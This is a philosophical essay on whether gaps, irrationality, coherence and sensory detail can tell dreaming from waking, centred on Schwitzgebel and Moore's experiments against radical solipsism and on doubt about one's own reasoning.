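# Telling dreams from waking by their gaps and irrationality, and what this means for doubt about reason

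## Dream doubt, solipsism and doubt about one's own reasoning

Dream skepticism is the argument that we lack knowledge of the world around us because we cannot rule out that we are dreaming. Philosophers have discussed it since antiquity, mostly as a problem about the senses. For example, a dreamer may seem to see a fire when there is none. But dreamers can also be wrong about their own reasoning. Mathematicians and logicians sometimes dream that they have solved an open problem and find on waking that they had no proof. According to Crispin Wright's *Scepticism and Dreaming* (1991), what they put together in the dream is in some cases not even well-formed.

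A mathematician might dream of working through a seemingly complete argument, and feel sure of it, when there is no proof. If she could not have known this while dreaming, it is unclear what she should think about the proof on her desk this afternoon, which also seems complete and which she also feels sure of.

One possible answer is that the dreamed proof had no steps. She dreamed of having a proof and felt the excitement, but the lemmas were missing, whereas this afternoon she can go through them one by one. Schwitzgebel and Moore (2015), in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, make a similar observation in passing. (Moore is Alan T. Moore, then Eric Schwitzgebel's graduate student, not G. E. Moore.) They seem to remember their dreams of losing at chess as vague or unrealistic about the moves, and a dream of proving Fermat's last theorem would be similar. They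 use the term "gappiness" for this lack of specifics that the real experience would have.

They also mention a worse problem than missing specifics, which they call delusive credulity. A dreamer may accept an absurdity, such as being their own father, without noticing that it is absurd. Someone that credulous might also accept a proof without lemmas. This somewhat weakens the tempting answer, and how much depends on what the skeptic's argument requires.

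### Descartes's argument

The classic version dates from 1641. Descartes, in *Meditations on First Philosophy*, resolves to withhold assent from every opinion that is not entirely certain. He cannot go through his opinions singly, so he examines where they come from, and most of them come from the senses. The First Meditation then proceeds roughly like this:

1. The senses sometimes deceive us, about things that are tiny or far away. This alone proves little. Barry Stroud (1984), in *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism*, compares a car that starts every morning for two years at sea level and then fails on a freezing mountain top. Its owner has no reason to distrust it back at home.
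2. So Descartes picks a case with nothing obviously wrong. He is sitting by the fire in a winter robe, with a piece of paper in his hands. It seems that only a madman could doubt this.
3. But he also sleeps, and in his sleep he has often been convinced of exactly this while lying undressed in bed.
4. He objects to himself that nothing in sleep is as distinct as what he now experiences. Then he recalls that similar thoughts have deceived him in his sleep before.
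5. He concludes that there are "no certain indicators" for telling waking from sleep, and so he cannot be certain of the fire, the robe or the paper.

In the fourth step, Descartes notices a difference in quality between dreams and his present experience, but he drops it almost at once. Someone who thinks dreams have gaps will say he dropped it too quickly. By the Sixth Meditation he has partly changed his mind, and proposes that waking experience connects with the rest of one's life in a way that dreams don't.

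On Stroud's reading, Descartes moves from doubting his own knowledge to doubting everyone's by treating his position by the fire as the best anyone could be in for learning about the world through the senses. If he lacks knowledge there, people in worse positions lack it too. This is like proving something about all isosceles triangles from a single example, which is legitimate as long as the proof doesn't rely on anything peculiar to that triangle.

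Stroud also explains why dreaming that something is so would rule out knowing it, even if the dream were true. G. E. Moore told of a Duke of Devonshire who dreamed that he was speaking in the House of Lords and woke to find that he was. The dream did not give the Duke knowledge that he was speaking, because its match with the facts was a coincidence. Descartes does not need a record of past dreams either. Stroud thinks the mere possibility of dreaming that one is sitting by a fire would be worrying even to someone who had never dreamed before.

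The argument needs a very accommodating view of what people can dream. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* states the requirement strongly, holding that dreams must be able to copy any waking experience. If there were even one waking experience that no dream could reproduce, a person having it could be sure, at least for that moment, of being awake. Following a real proof line by line and losing at chess to moves one could not have thought of both seem to be candidates. But the person would also have to be able to recognize the experience for what it was.

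### The stricter form

Descartes was after certainty, and a reader may reply that nobody needs certainty about fires. Wright, building on Stroud's analysis, therefore begins with a version about knowledge. It has two premises:

(a) Nobody ever knows, at the moment in question, that they are not dreaming.

(b) Descartes knows that he is sitting by the fire only if he is not dreaming.

These two do no damage on their own. Premise (b) requires Descartes to *be* awake, and perhaps he is. To get from there to a requirement that he *know* he is awake, the argument uses what Wright calls Descartes' Principle: to know a proposition, one must know that every condition holds which one knows to be necessary for knowing it. In symbols, with K for "one knows that":

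If K(Kp → q), then Kp → Kq.

Let p be "I am sitting by the fire" and q be "I am not dreaming". Descartes has thought about (b) and knows it to be true, so the principle applies and gives:

(c) Descartes knows that he is sitting by the fire only if he knows that he is not dreaming.

But by (a) he does not know that he is not dreaming. Therefore he does not know that he is sitting by the fire. Since his was the best case of perceptual knowledge, we have no other perceptual knowledge either.

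One could resist the argument by rejecting its principle. If we substitute Kp for q, the "if" clause becomes trivial, since anyone can know that if they know p then they know p. The principle then yields Kp → KKp, which says that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. Many philosophers deny this, especially those who take knowledge to be a reliable connection with the facts, which a person might have without being able to tell. Wright finds little comfort in this reply. If it works, we may well have knowledge, but a skeptic can still claim that we have no grounds for saying that we do, which is nearly as bad.

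Wright thinks premise (a) is easier to attack. Descartes showed at most that there are no conclusive signs of being awake, and it is unclear why it should follow that nobody ever knows that they are awake. If knowledge does require conclusive signs, we lose very little by giving up the word "know" and keeping the well-supported opinion that we are awake.

So he rebuilds the argument around what he calls warrant. Roughly, a person has warrant for a belief if they have sufficient reason for it and if nothing about how they came to believe it would, if known, make the fact that they believe it worthless as evidence. Someone who believes that it is raining because of a vivid, orderly dream may be perfectly reasonable, and may even be right, but has no warrant.

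Suppose a person tries to acquire warrant for the belief that they are awake by a test, such as pinching themselves. The result can be no better supported than their belief that they carried out the test properly, a premise Wright calls the Proper Execution Principle. Carrying it out properly includes really doing it rather than dreaming that one did, so it seems that they would need the warrant before they started. The principle also applies to looking for gaps, since checking a proof for missing lemmas is a test that one might dream of having done.

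Wright does not accept the skeptical conclusion, because he thinks a parallel argument about reasoning would undermine itself. But he grants Descartes that dreaming and perceiving differ in what causes the experience, and that the experience itself cannot show what caused it. This limits what gaps can establish, because no amount of detail in an experience makes it logically impossible that it is a dream. Detail could still be good evidence of being awake, since most evidence falls short of proof.

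Stroud is more pessimistic about answering the challenge directly. He argues that if knowing anything about the world requires knowing that one is not dreaming, nobody can ever meet that requirement, and the only hope is that knowledge does not require it. The question is still open. Hamdo (2025), in *Imagination and belief in dreams*, argues that the worry remains even if dreamers only imagine believing things, because dreaming would still feel like believing.

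### Dreaming now and dreaming always

"I might be dreaming" can express two doubts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* treats separately. The now-dreaming doubt is about whether one is awake at this moment, and the always-dreaming doubt is about whether one has ever been awake.

Both start from a likeness between dreams and waking life, but the likeness can be fairly weak. For the now-dreaming doubt, it is enough that a dream could conceivably seem realistic while it lasts, even when the dreamer reflects on it. The dream may still seem ridiculous after the dreamer wakes. People who have never remembered a lifelike dream can accept this possibility.

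The always-dreaming doubt needs a further supposition. We do not think that outside objects produce our dreams, and for all we know, the processes that produce what we call waking experience are no more connected to such objects. Someone can raise this doubt while granting that they are now in the state everyone calls being awake.

Gaps in dreams can perhaps help with the doubt that one is dreaming now, but they can hardly help with the doubt that one has always been dreaming. A person who remembers hazy games of chess from dreams and detailed ones from waking life can ask which sort the present game resembles. But if that person has always been dreaming, the detailed games were dreams too, and detail was never a sign of being awake.

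### Senses, world and reason

There is another distinction to make, about what exactly a dreamer, or a person afraid of being one, has reason to doubt.

When Descartes doubts that he is sitting by the fire, he is doubting his senses. If he is dreaming, he is wrong about the fire and the robe, but he still has a body, which is asleep in a bed in a house. Someone who thinks "maybe this is a dream" ordinarily assumes that there is a world and doubts only whether they are perceiving it.

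Radical solipsism is the view that nothing exists except one's own stream of conscious experience, not even an unconscious part of one's mind. Schwitzgebel and Moore discuss Bertrand Russell's example of a cat that goes out of sight and later turns up hungry. On the solipsist's view, there was no cat in the meantime and there is no hunger now, only patches of color that behave as if there were a hungry cat. This view goes well beyond dreaming as most people understand it, since ordinary dreamers have sleeping brains.

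Yet a solipsist doubts only what lies outside their own mind and can still trust their reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Moore want to test solipsism by experiment from the inside, and they allow themselves deduction, induction, introspection and memory of the experiments, all of which a solipsist can accept.

Suppose someone dreams of discovering a new whole number between 5 and 6 (another of Schwitzgebel and Moore's examples) and is delighted. The dreamer has failed to notice a contradiction, which is a different mistake from being wrong about whether there is a desk in the room, or a room at all. Noticing contradictions is a rational capacity, like following an argument, calculating and weighing evidence. A person who wonders whether their own rational capacities are failing in this way has a doubt about reasoning.

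A person can doubt their own reasoning without dream doubt or solipsism, and can have either of those without doubting their reasoning. Late at night, someone may be sure that the restaurant table is there but unsure whether they have added up the bill correctly. Descartes, at the end of his dream argument, would doubt the table but not the arithmetic, because two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. To put arithmetic in doubt, he adds the supposition that a deceiving God has made him so that he goes wrong whenever he adds two and three. He notes that this doubt doesn't depend on such a God, because if he came about by chance, he is even more likely to be badly made.

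That would be a permanent defect, and a hypothetical one. The dreamer with the new number suggests a temporary and much more familiar defect. Schwitzgebel and Moore say in a single sentence that real dream doubt might include doubt about one's basic rational capacities, and that "such doubts outrun simply solipsistic doubts". They don't develop the point, since their target is solipsism.

The remark needs a qualification, because a person who doubts their reasoning need not deny that anything exists, and in that sense doubts less than the solipsist does. But the solipsist can still argue, whereas this person is unsure of the reasoning they would need to argue, including whatever they would use to check a proof for missing steps.

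How often dreamers are in this state is an empirical question. People report dreams most often when woken from REM sleep, a stage with rapid eye movements and almost no muscle tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) gives rates of 81.9% for awakenings from REM sleep and 43% for awakenings from other sleep. In some dreams, which researchers call lucid, the dreamer knows that they are dreaming. Lucid dreamers in laboratories have signaled this while still asleep by moving their eyes in a prearranged pattern, so evidently not every dreamer is fooled about everything.

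That leaves two questions. Do gaps and irrationality distinguish dreams from waking life in a way that a person could use at the time? And if a dreamer's judgment may be impaired, does the remaining doubt apply only to the senses, or also to the reasoning one would use to try to answer it?

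## The argument from chess moves and prime numbers

The remark about dreamed chess comes from Schwitzgebel and Moore's argument against radical solipsism. In one of their experiments, Schwitzgebel lost 17 games of chess. An obvious objection is that he could have dreamed losing them. They give two answers, and only the first bears on whether he was awake.

### What a solipsist can assume

Most attempts to refute solipsism have aimed at certainty. Schwitzgebel and Moore think Descartes and Kant failed to reach it, and that other philosophers have either changed the subject or, like G. E. Moore, assumed in their proofs what the solipsist doubts.

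Schwitzgebel and Moore prefer Bertrand Russell's approach. Russell granted that all of life could, without contradiction, be a dream, but he thought that real objects explain our experience better. He knew that dreams contain cats and voices too, and replied in one sentence that science can more or less explain dreams if there is a physical world. Schwitzgebel and Moore find this inadequate, since a solipsist could explain the cats just as sketchily, as projections of their own mind. But they keep the idea of treating solipsism as a hypothesis to be weighed against others, and they add experiments.

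Besides introspection, they allow themselves ordinary reasoning, scientific method and any concepts they already have, so long as using these doesn't presuppose an external world. They can rely on memories formed since the experiments began, but not on earlier ones.

They exclude yesterday partly because a solipsist may doubt it and partly because free recall is selective, which makes for poor science. The paper is written in the first person, as Schwitzgebel's thoughts on a single day. He drafted it beforehand with dummy results from pilot experiments, so that he could actually think the thoughts as the real results came in. Because he is not yet entitled to believe that his coauthor exists, he calls him "seeming-Alan".

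Solipsists need not claim to control their own experience. If solipsism implied such control, it would be easy to refute, since Schwitzgebel willed himself to draw the queen of clubs from a deck and drew the ten of diamonds. When he closes his eyes, he sees shifting colors that he can neither predict nor direct, and a solipsist can accept these as patterns in experience with nothing existing outside it.

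According to Schwitzgebel and Moore, a solipsist should not expect evidence of something that reasons better than the solipsist does, or that keeps its details while the solipsist forgets them. A solipsist could prevent such evidence from counting against solipsism by predicting nothing, or by copying whatever a believer in an external world predicts. Either choice makes solipsism a bad hypothesis by ordinary scientific standards.

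### Prime numbers

For the first experiment, Schwitzgebel seemed to remember programming a spreadsheet to produce arbitrary numbers between 1000 and 4000, leaving out multiples of 2, 3 and 5, and to label each one "prime" or "nonprime". He spent about two seconds guessing whether each of 20 numbers was prime, then had the spreadsheet label them, and finally worked out the answers by hand. If nothing exists outside his stream of experience, the labels should be no more accurate than his guesses.

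His hand calculations agreed with the spreadsheet on 19 of the 20 numbers and with his guesses on 11. When he repeated the experiment with Roman numerals, the figures were 19 and 13. He calculated that the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below .02 in the first version and about .05 in the second. A statistics program later gave .008 and .044.

He later found from his notes that both disagreements with the spreadsheet came from his own mistakes, one in long division and one in converting a Roman numeral. So the spreadsheet was apparently right all 40 times. This helps the argument a little, because the spreadsheet did better than even his slow, careful work. But it also shows that the check was only as reliable as his arithmetic that day.

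It is hard for a solipsist to explain the right labels as just a law of experience. Solipsists can accept some laws, such as that Schwitzgebel's visual field seems to shift to the right when he seems to move his eyes to the left. But this law would have to connect the look of a numeral with the word "prime", and primes don't look alike. The numbers 1867 and 3023 are prime and 1387 is not, yet 1867 looks at least as much like 1387 as like 3023. MMCCCXXXIII is also prime and looks like none of them. The primes share a mathematical property, but Schwitzgebel was not aware of it when the labels appeared.

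Schwitzgebel and Moore think solipsism more naturally predicts what one would expect in a dream, namely that the labels have nothing to do with primeness except where the dreamer has guessed correctly. This is already a fairly specific claim about dreams. A dreamer might trust a whole column of labels, but on this view the labels would be wrong about as often as the dreamer's own guesses.

### Forgotten lists

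In the second experiment, Moore read out 20 three-digit numbers twice. Schwitzgebel recalled as many as he could and then tried to pick out the originals from a list of 40. They did the same with 20 groups of three letters, this time with a two-minute delay. He recalled 7 of the numbers and recognized 14, and he recalled 8 of the letter groups and recognized 18. Moore then showed him what were supposedly the full original lists.

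It is not obvious how a solipsist who had forgotten most of the items could check that these were the same lists. Moore had therefore generated each list by a simple rule, which he now revealed. The numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012 without its initial zeros (497, 017, 892 and so on). The letters were every other letter of the best-known lines of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech (IAE, DEM and so on). Schwitzgebel confirmed by hand that the lists he now saw followed these rules. The items he remembered from the first lists followed them too, so the first lists, including the items he had forgotten, had very probably come from the same rules.

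Schwitzgebel and Moore estimate that even with a billion simple rules to choose from, the odds that one would fit seven remembered items by coincidence are about one in a million. They count a match only if an item has the same position on both lists. If one ignores order, the odds for the numbers are more like one in 2,500, which is still good enough.

So it seems that something stored the lists when he didn't remember them. A solipsist could suppose that learning the rule caused, backward in time, his earlier experience of the lists, or that hearing a group of letters caused him to see the same group minutes later with nothing connecting the two events. Schwitzgebel and Moore don't rule out these possibilities, but they think a hypothesis that needs them has a serious problem.

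### Twenty games of chess

Schwitzgebel believes he is bad at chess and Moore is good at it. They played 20 games of speed chess with about five seconds per move. Schwitzgebel lost 17 and won 2, and one ended in stalemate. If the players were equally good, a result this lopsided in 19 decided games would have a probability below one in a thousand. If solipsism is true, nothing plays chess better than Schwitzgebel does, so he should not lose more often than expected by chance.

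One objection is that he may have secretly wanted to lose, since losing would support his thesis. He replies that he should have been able to detect a conscious wish to lose, but he detected a wish to win. An unconscious wish would be part of an unconscious mind, and he doesn't have one if radical solipsism is true.

Schwitzgebel and Moore conclude that there is an external world, but they conclude almost nothing about what it is like. It could be material, divine, an evil demon, or an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel. In a footnote, Moore agrees that he exists but isn't sure he should accept that Schwitzgebel does, since the experiment gives the person who keeps winning no evidence of a superior mind.

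### Could he have dreamed it?

Schwitzgebel admits that he might easily dream of losing at chess again and again. His first answer is that the moves in dreamed games have gaps. In the experiment, though, he faced specific moves that surprised him and exploited flaws in his plans, and he could see afterward why they were good.

Schwitzgebel's point in *The Weirdness of the World* is that it is much easier to imagine that something happens than to imagine it in detail. He can imagine losing every game for a year, but not an expert's brilliant play, because he would have to come up with the moves himself, and he is bad at that. He acknowledges that Karl Popper had argued similarly against solipsism, pointing out that he could not have written Shakespeare's plays.

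Schwitzgebel and Moore's second answer is that even if a dream did contain brilliant moves, something other than Schwitzgebel's conscious mind must have come up with them. If it was an unconscious part of his mind that excels at chess, then something exists besides his stream of conscious experience, and radical solipsism is false even though he is asleep.

This depends on a narrow definition of solipsism, which Schwitzgebel chose deliberately. In *Is solipsism simple* (2012), he tells a reader that once we have established an unconscious mind, he thinks the external world will follow soon enough. Philosophers also use "solipsism" for weaker views. *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism* cites the 2015 paper for the strong view, and contrasts it with the view that we do not know that other people are conscious. Someone who believes in their own unconscious mind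 and nothing else can accept all of Schwitzgebel's results.

An ordinary person who worries that they are dreaming can agree that brilliant chess moves must come from somewhere beyond the conscious mind, and still wonder whether the whole game is a dream. Most people think that their sleeping brain produces their dreams, and that they are unaware of most of what it does. If the unconscious can play chess well, a dream could contain good chess, which makes it harder to rule out that one is dreaming now.

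That leaves the first answer, which relies on what Schwitzgebel seems to remember about his dreams. He may remember them wrongly, and dream research can help settle whether he does. But his own rules also exclude these memories, because he allowed himself none from before the experiments began. He could perhaps say that vagueness is part of his concept of a dream, since he is allowed to keep his concepts. But reserving the word "dream" for vague experiences would not rule out that he is asleep and having a detailed experience.

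The second answer avoids this difficulty because it relies only on the moves in front of him and his knowledge that he did not think of them. He and Moore therefore have a decent reply to a solipsist, but a much weaker one to the worry that one might be dreaming. They seem to be aware of this, since they remark between the two answers that dream doubt might extend to one's rational capacities.

### A checkmate one can check

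A definite game makes the first answer easier to assess. Suppose Schwitzgebel has the black pieces.

In one version, Moore moves something and Schwitzgebel's heart sinks. He sees that his position is hopeless, and Moore announces checkmate. If someone asked Schwitzgebel where the pieces were, he could not say.

In another version, the game goes like this, in standard notation:

1. e4 e5
2. Nf3 d6
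3. Bc4 Bg4
4. Nc3 g6
5. Nxe5 Bxd1
6. Bxf7+ Ke7
7. Nd5 checkmate

On move 5, White takes a pawn with a knight and leaves the queen, the strongest piece, open to capture. Black captures it, and two moves later the game is over. This probably comes as a shock to Black, who can nevertheless confirm the result by going through the eight squares around the king on e7:

- Black's own pieces occupy d8, f8 and d6.
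- The white knight on e5 guards d7 and f7.
- The white bishop on f7 guards e8 and e6.
- The white knight on d5, which gives the check, also guards f6.

No black piece can capture the knight on d5, and nothing can block a check from a knight. So it really is checkmate.

Finding the fifth move is hard for a weak player, who sees mainly that it loses the queen. Checking it afterward takes a minute and requires only knowing the rules. Similarly, few people can see at a glance that 1387 is not prime, but anyone can check this by multiplying 19 by 73. The experiments depend on this difference, because Schwitzgebel must be unable to produce the answers himself but able to recognize them as correct.

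The first version of the game contains nothing to check. It involves only an experience of losing, which even a terrible chess player's mind can produce unaided. When Schwitzgebel reported the games on his blog in August 2012, a reader asked whether someone who types faster than he does would also prove an external world. He replied that it would, if he could establish that such a person existed. But the experience of seemingly watching fast typing might be only a feature of his own experience, with no skill behind it, and the vague dream of losing at chess has the same problem.

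Specific examples also make errors visible. In a draft of *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel gives 1367 as an example of a number that is not prime. A reader who divides it by every prime up to 31 will find that it is prime.

The checkmate above is not an ideal example, because it is a well-known trap. Schwitzgebel might have read about it and forgotten doing so, and a dream could replay it. This possibility matters a good deal for the argument that he isn't dreaming, but hardly at all for the argument against solipsism, since knowledge he has forgotten is also outside his stream of experience. A person who wants to use chess as evidence of being awake needs moves that they could not have come up with and have not seen before, and they can't easily be sure that they haven't seen a move before.

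The chess experiment also does not fully support the use Schwitzgebel and Moore make of it, because their statistics cover only who won. One could dream a score of 17 to 2 without dreaming a single move, and the calculated probability would be the same. The quality of the moves is what separates the experiment from a dream, but they did not measure it. They offer no record of the games, only Schwitzgebel's impression that the moves were clever and that he appreciated them in retrospect. The prime number experiment is better in this respect, because Schwitzgebel checked every label against his own calculation.

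Even a move-by-move check can fail, because a dreamer could go through the eight squares, overlook that one is free, and feel satisfied. Checking specific moves helps only someone who can still tell whether a square is guarded.

### Objections from readers

In the 2012 version of the dream passage, Schwitzgebel wrote about dreaming of *having proven* Fermat's last theorem, which he later changed to *proving* it. One can dream of having proved a theorem without dreaming any steps, whereas a dream of proving it would seem to involve some steps, even if they are nonsense. His example of an absurdity that a dreamer might accept was his daughter growing wings, which he later replaced with his being his own father. He also had not yet mentioned an unconscious chess player in this passage. He wrote only that, whether or not he was dreaming, consistently clever moves would be hard to explain without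 something smarter than his conscious mind. But he appealed to the unconscious mind elsewhere in the post, and he relied on it heavily when readers objected.

One reader picked out the words "as I seem to remember". If we are always dreaming, the reader argued, then however things seem to us is how they seem in a dream, so it makes no sense to say that dreams seem different. Schwitzgebel replied that the reader might be right about dreams, which was why he was addressing simple solipsistic doubt and not full dream doubt. He may have conceded more than he had to, since the objection applies to the always-dreaming doubt but not the now-dreaming doubt.

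Another reader suggested that a solipsist's mind could be divided. He sometimes played chess against himself, turning the board around after every move. In one game, White was losing and used threats against Black's queen to hide an attack on the king. When he played Black, he did not notice that White was two turns from checkmate. If a person can surprise himself in this way, perhaps Moore's strategy was at the edge of Schwitzgebel's consciousness all along.

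Schwitzgebel answered that if the hidden strategist is not conscious, solipsism is false, and if it is conscious, he should be able to notice it. He can notice the hum of a refrigerator at the edge of his awareness by turning his attention to it, but he can't notice Moore's plans this way. He allowed that a part of his mind might be conscious, too peripheral for introspection, and much better at chess than the rest of him, but he thought this was strained without a clearer case for it.

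In the reader's example, the same player played both White and Black, with the same skill, and overlooked a threat he had made himself. This shows that people can surprise themselves at chess, but not that they can consistently outplay themselves, as Schwitzgebel's 17 losses would require.

A later commenter gave a better example from dreams, which sometimes build from the start toward a final twist that the dreamer doesn't see coming. Schwitzgebel gave his usual reply, that an unconscious mind preparing the twist would be enough to refute solipsism, and admitted that his definition made things easier for him. The example is harder to dismiss when the aim is to tell dreams from waking life, because if dreams can surprise us with a plot, surprise alone is poor evidence of being awake. Chess moves would have to be good as well as surprising to be better evidence.

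The most radical suggestion came from a reader who borrowed Schwitzgebel's word "gappy". Perhaps I am insane, the reader wrote, and the things that I think are connected are really "gappy like dreams". In that case, the chess game might have all its moves, but the thinking that connects them would have gaps. A player might look at the square f6 and be convinced that the knight guards it, although this doesn't follow from anything on the board. Schwitzgebel said he could not claim that his approach would work against views this radical. It could hardly do so, since he had assumed ordinary reasoning from the start.

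### The satellite in *Solaris*

After doing the experiments, Schwitzgebel and Moore discovered that a character in a science fiction novel had done something similar to the first one. The novel is Stanisław Lem's *Solaris*, published in 1961. Its narrator, a scientist named Kris Kelvin, is on a research station at a strange planet and suspects that he has gone mad. SelfAwarePatterns' *Proof that the external world exists* (2014) reproduces the passage from Schwitzgebel's discussion of it. (It is in English, from a version that a translator made from the French and not from Lem's Polish, as Brians, in *Study Materials*, points out, so the exact wording should not bear much weight.)

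Kelvin asks a satellite for the galactic meridians it is crossing, at intervals of 22 seconds and to five decimal places. When the printed answer arrives, he puts it in a drawer without looking at it and works on the equations himself for an hour or more. He reasons that even a deranged brain could not secretly carry out the calculations of the station's giant computer. If the two sets of figures agree, the computer must exist, he must really have used it, and he is not delirious.

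Hiding the printout is a good precaution because it prevents Kelvin from adjusting his own calculation to match, and a vague impression of some numbers would fail a comparison to five decimal places. But Kelvin wants to know that he is sane, which is much more than Schwitzgebel and Moore try to establish. They need only show that something calculates better than Schwitzgebel's conscious mind, and they would accept an unconscious calculator.

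A reader of SelfAwarePatterns objected that the test fails even within the novel. The planet's ocean creates copies of people from the crew's past, and could also fake the numbers on both sheets when Kelvin compares them. The objection seems right about Kelvin's test, since matching sheets would not prove that the computer had calculated anything, but it doesn't help a solipsist, because an ocean that fakes numbers would itself be something besides Kelvin's experience.

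Even if the ocean plays no part, Kelvin may be delirious and judge that two sheets of different figures agree. Schwitzgebel and Moore can set this possibility aside because they are not testing Schwitzgebel's reason, but Kelvin is testing his own reason and so can't.

### The argument in *The Weirdness of the World*

Schwitzgebel retells the experiments in a chapter written with Moore for his 2024 book. He reports the 2012 results and remarks in a note that perhaps he should refresh his confidence by repeating the experiments. He apparently did try again to draw the queen of clubs, and got the seven of spades. The chapter's answer to the dream objection is almost unchanged.

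He still concludes that something exists beyond his own experience, but he emphasizes more strongly how little this is. He has shown only that the external world can host intelligence and keep some of its properties for a few hours. He warns against treating this as a foundation for rebuilding all our ordinary beliefs, since even this conclusion required many background assumptions and judgments of plausibility. Moore's footnote has become a postscript, in which he proposes that the two of them switch roles for a while.

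In a short note on the sentence about rational capacities, Schwitzgebel considers doubt that extends to one's own reasoning. He thinks it strengthens the case for at least a small amount of doubt about whether one is dreaming, even though it might seem too extreme to worry about, because it also makes one's arguments for a more ordinary view of the world less trustworthy.

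## Coherence, sensory detail and other signs of being awake

Schwitzgebel's argument from chess moves is one version of a broader view, that people can recognize waking experience by some quality it has. He relies on intelligible content, because the moves on the board make sense when he examines them. Other philosophers have relied on how vivid and detailed sensory experience is, or on how well experience connects from moment to moment and with what the person remembers.

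An experience can have some of these qualities without the others. Someone could dream of a searing pain and have no idea how they were hurt. They could also dream of a brightly lit chess game that runs smoothly to the end, even though the pieces move in ways the rules forbid. A person who regains consciousness after fainting in a dark, silent room experiences little sensory detail and no continuity, but may still be able to prove in their head that there is no largest prime number.

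### Connecting the present with the past

By the end of the *Meditations*, Descartes thinks coherence is a sign of being awake. He is sure he is awake when he can tell where the things he perceives come from, where they are and when they appeared, and can connect his perception of them "without interruption" with the rest of his life. Seeing a friend come in from the hall and sit down would meet this test. In dreams, he notes, people suddenly appear and vanish, and memory seldom links what happens to waking events.

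The test checks only for continuity, so a dull afternoon passes as easily as a vivid one. For Descartes, it also depends on God's benevolence, which Nota (2024) argues in *A Transcendental Approach to Dream Skepticism* is what ultimately separates dreams from perceptions in the *Meditations*, since a benevolent God would not let Descartes be mistaken all the time. A reader who doesn't believe in such a God can still treat continuity as evidence of being awake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test is good enough for practical purposes but not fail-safe, and Hobbes objected at once that a person might dream of passing it.

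Nota's own related proposal draws on Kant. Because some dreams feel real, Nota thinks that how an experience feels can't show whether we are awake, and asks instead whether the experience meets the conditions for knowing objects at all. One condition is that there are lasting things in space that don't come and go at random. Nota says dreams don't regularly meet such conditions. But a dream could still happen to meet them, and a person who worries that they are dreaming now is worried about that kind of dream.

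Adam Leite makes the coherence test more demanding in *Austin, Dreams, and Skepticism* (2009). He observes that dreams lack a reasonably full "backstory", an account of one's recent and distant past that makes sense of where one is and what one is doing. He grants that dreamers often feel sure that their situation fits their past, and says that he regularly has such dreams, but that his dreams never supply the actual memories. The test therefore requires producing the memories, not just feeling that they are available.

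As an example, Leite asks whether he might only be dreaming that he is revising yesterday's lecture notes, with tea he bought last week, while listening to a song he played constantly in graduate school ten years ago and on the drive to Lake Superior on his honeymoon seventeen years ago. He argues that anyone who asks a question like that already has the backstory, and so is not dreaming.

This test relies on intelligible content as well as continuity, since the memories have to explain the present. It seems better than Descartes's version, but it works only if dreamers can't make up a past on demand. A dreamer who wonders how they got to the airport might immediately seem to remember a taxi. A dozen consistent answers of this kind would be harder to produce, though it isn't obvious how many would be enough to show that someone is awake.

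Daniel Gregory's *Is it Possible to Have Episodic Memories During Non-Lucid Dreams?* gives Leite some indirect support. Gregory argues that people probably can't remember particular past events during ordinary dreams, at least if a real memory must dispose a person to take it into account when judging what happened in the past. However, a dream could pass Leite's test with seeming memories, and Gregory's argument doesn't exclude those because it is only about real ones.

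Some dreams evidently also fit into a person's life well enough to pass for memories. People with narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, are prone to confusing dreams with reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the resulting false beliefs can last for days or weeks, and that some people have acted on them, occasionally with legal consequences.

### Pain and sensory detail

John Locke used a test that requires no memory. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he invites a skeptic who thinks everything may be a dream to put his hand into a glassmaker's furnace, and remarks that the skeptic may end up more certain than he would like.

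Locke's test assumes that no dream contains agony as intense as that of being in a fire. He thinks we already know the difference between dreaming of being in a fire and being in one, so nobody has to carry out the test. A pinch is more practical but weaker, since a dream would need to produce only a small pain to match it. While writing *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2014) pinched himself and felt a vivid sting. He believes that pain is duller in dreams, but he is not all that sure that he couldn't dream of a vivid pinch.

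He puts more weight on detail in several senses at once. In his office, he sees his screen, his cluttered desk and a freeway outside the window while he hears the traffic and his own typing. He may also feel the chair against his back and taste the last of his coffee. On the theories he favors, dreams consist of images like those in a daydream, which are sketchy and often leave even colors unspecified. Dreaming of standing on the field at Waterloo would then be more like imagining the field than seeing it.

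This argument claims both that dreams consist of images and that images are sketchy. One can accept the first claim and deny the second. Hamdo, for example, thinks dreams consist of vivid, immersive imagery that arises without the dreamer's control, unlike images we form deliberately.

People's dreams also seem to differ a good deal. In *Deep Aphantasia*, two researchers, Derek and Loren, report that they have never been able to form mental pictures. Yet Derek has dreams whose sights and sounds seem fully realistic to him, while Loren sees and hears nothing in hers. If her report is right, seeing a room is excellent evidence that she is awake, but Derek can conclude very little from seeing one. They present their reports as anecdotes, but these are enough to show that a sign one person can rely on may be worthless to another.

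### Imagining a second scene

Gregory (2023), in *Imagining a Way Out of Dream Skepticism*, proposes a test that doesn't depend on how vivid anything is. It relies on a supposed limit of the imagination, that nobody can have two separate images in the same sense at the same time. Applied to sight, the reasoning would go like this:

1. If I am dreaming, the scene before me consists of visual images.
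2. I cannot have two separate visual images at once.
3. While the scene before me remains, I am also picturing something else, such as the kitchen of the house I grew up in.
4. So the scene before me does not consist of images, and I am not dreaming.

The experience of a foggy street would pass this test if someone could picture a kitchen while looking at the fog. A dream of a sunny street would fail it, because the kitchen would have to replace the street or become part of it.

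The first step is controversial because many philosophers think dream experiences are more like hallucinations than images. But it is less demanding than the full imagination model of dreaming, which usually adds that dreamers only imagine believing things, so one could accept Gregory's test and still hold that dreamers have real beliefs. Gregory (2024), in *Content determination in dreams supports the imagination theory*, calls such mixed positions rare, and Colin McGinn's appears to be the only example.

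The third step requires a person to notice whether two experiences are simultaneous. A dreamer might switch quickly between the street and the kitchen and mistake this for having both at once, or might only have the impression of having succeeded. Derek could never pass the visual version, awake or asleep, because he can't picture a kitchen. He can hear snippets of symphonies in his head at will, so he could do the test with sounds. Whiteley (2020), in *Aphantasia, imagination and dreaming*, considers a version of the imagination model on which dreaming involves only involuntary imagining. If that is right, Derek's dreams could still consist of images, and he couldn't tell whether he is dreaming from his failure to picture a kitchen.

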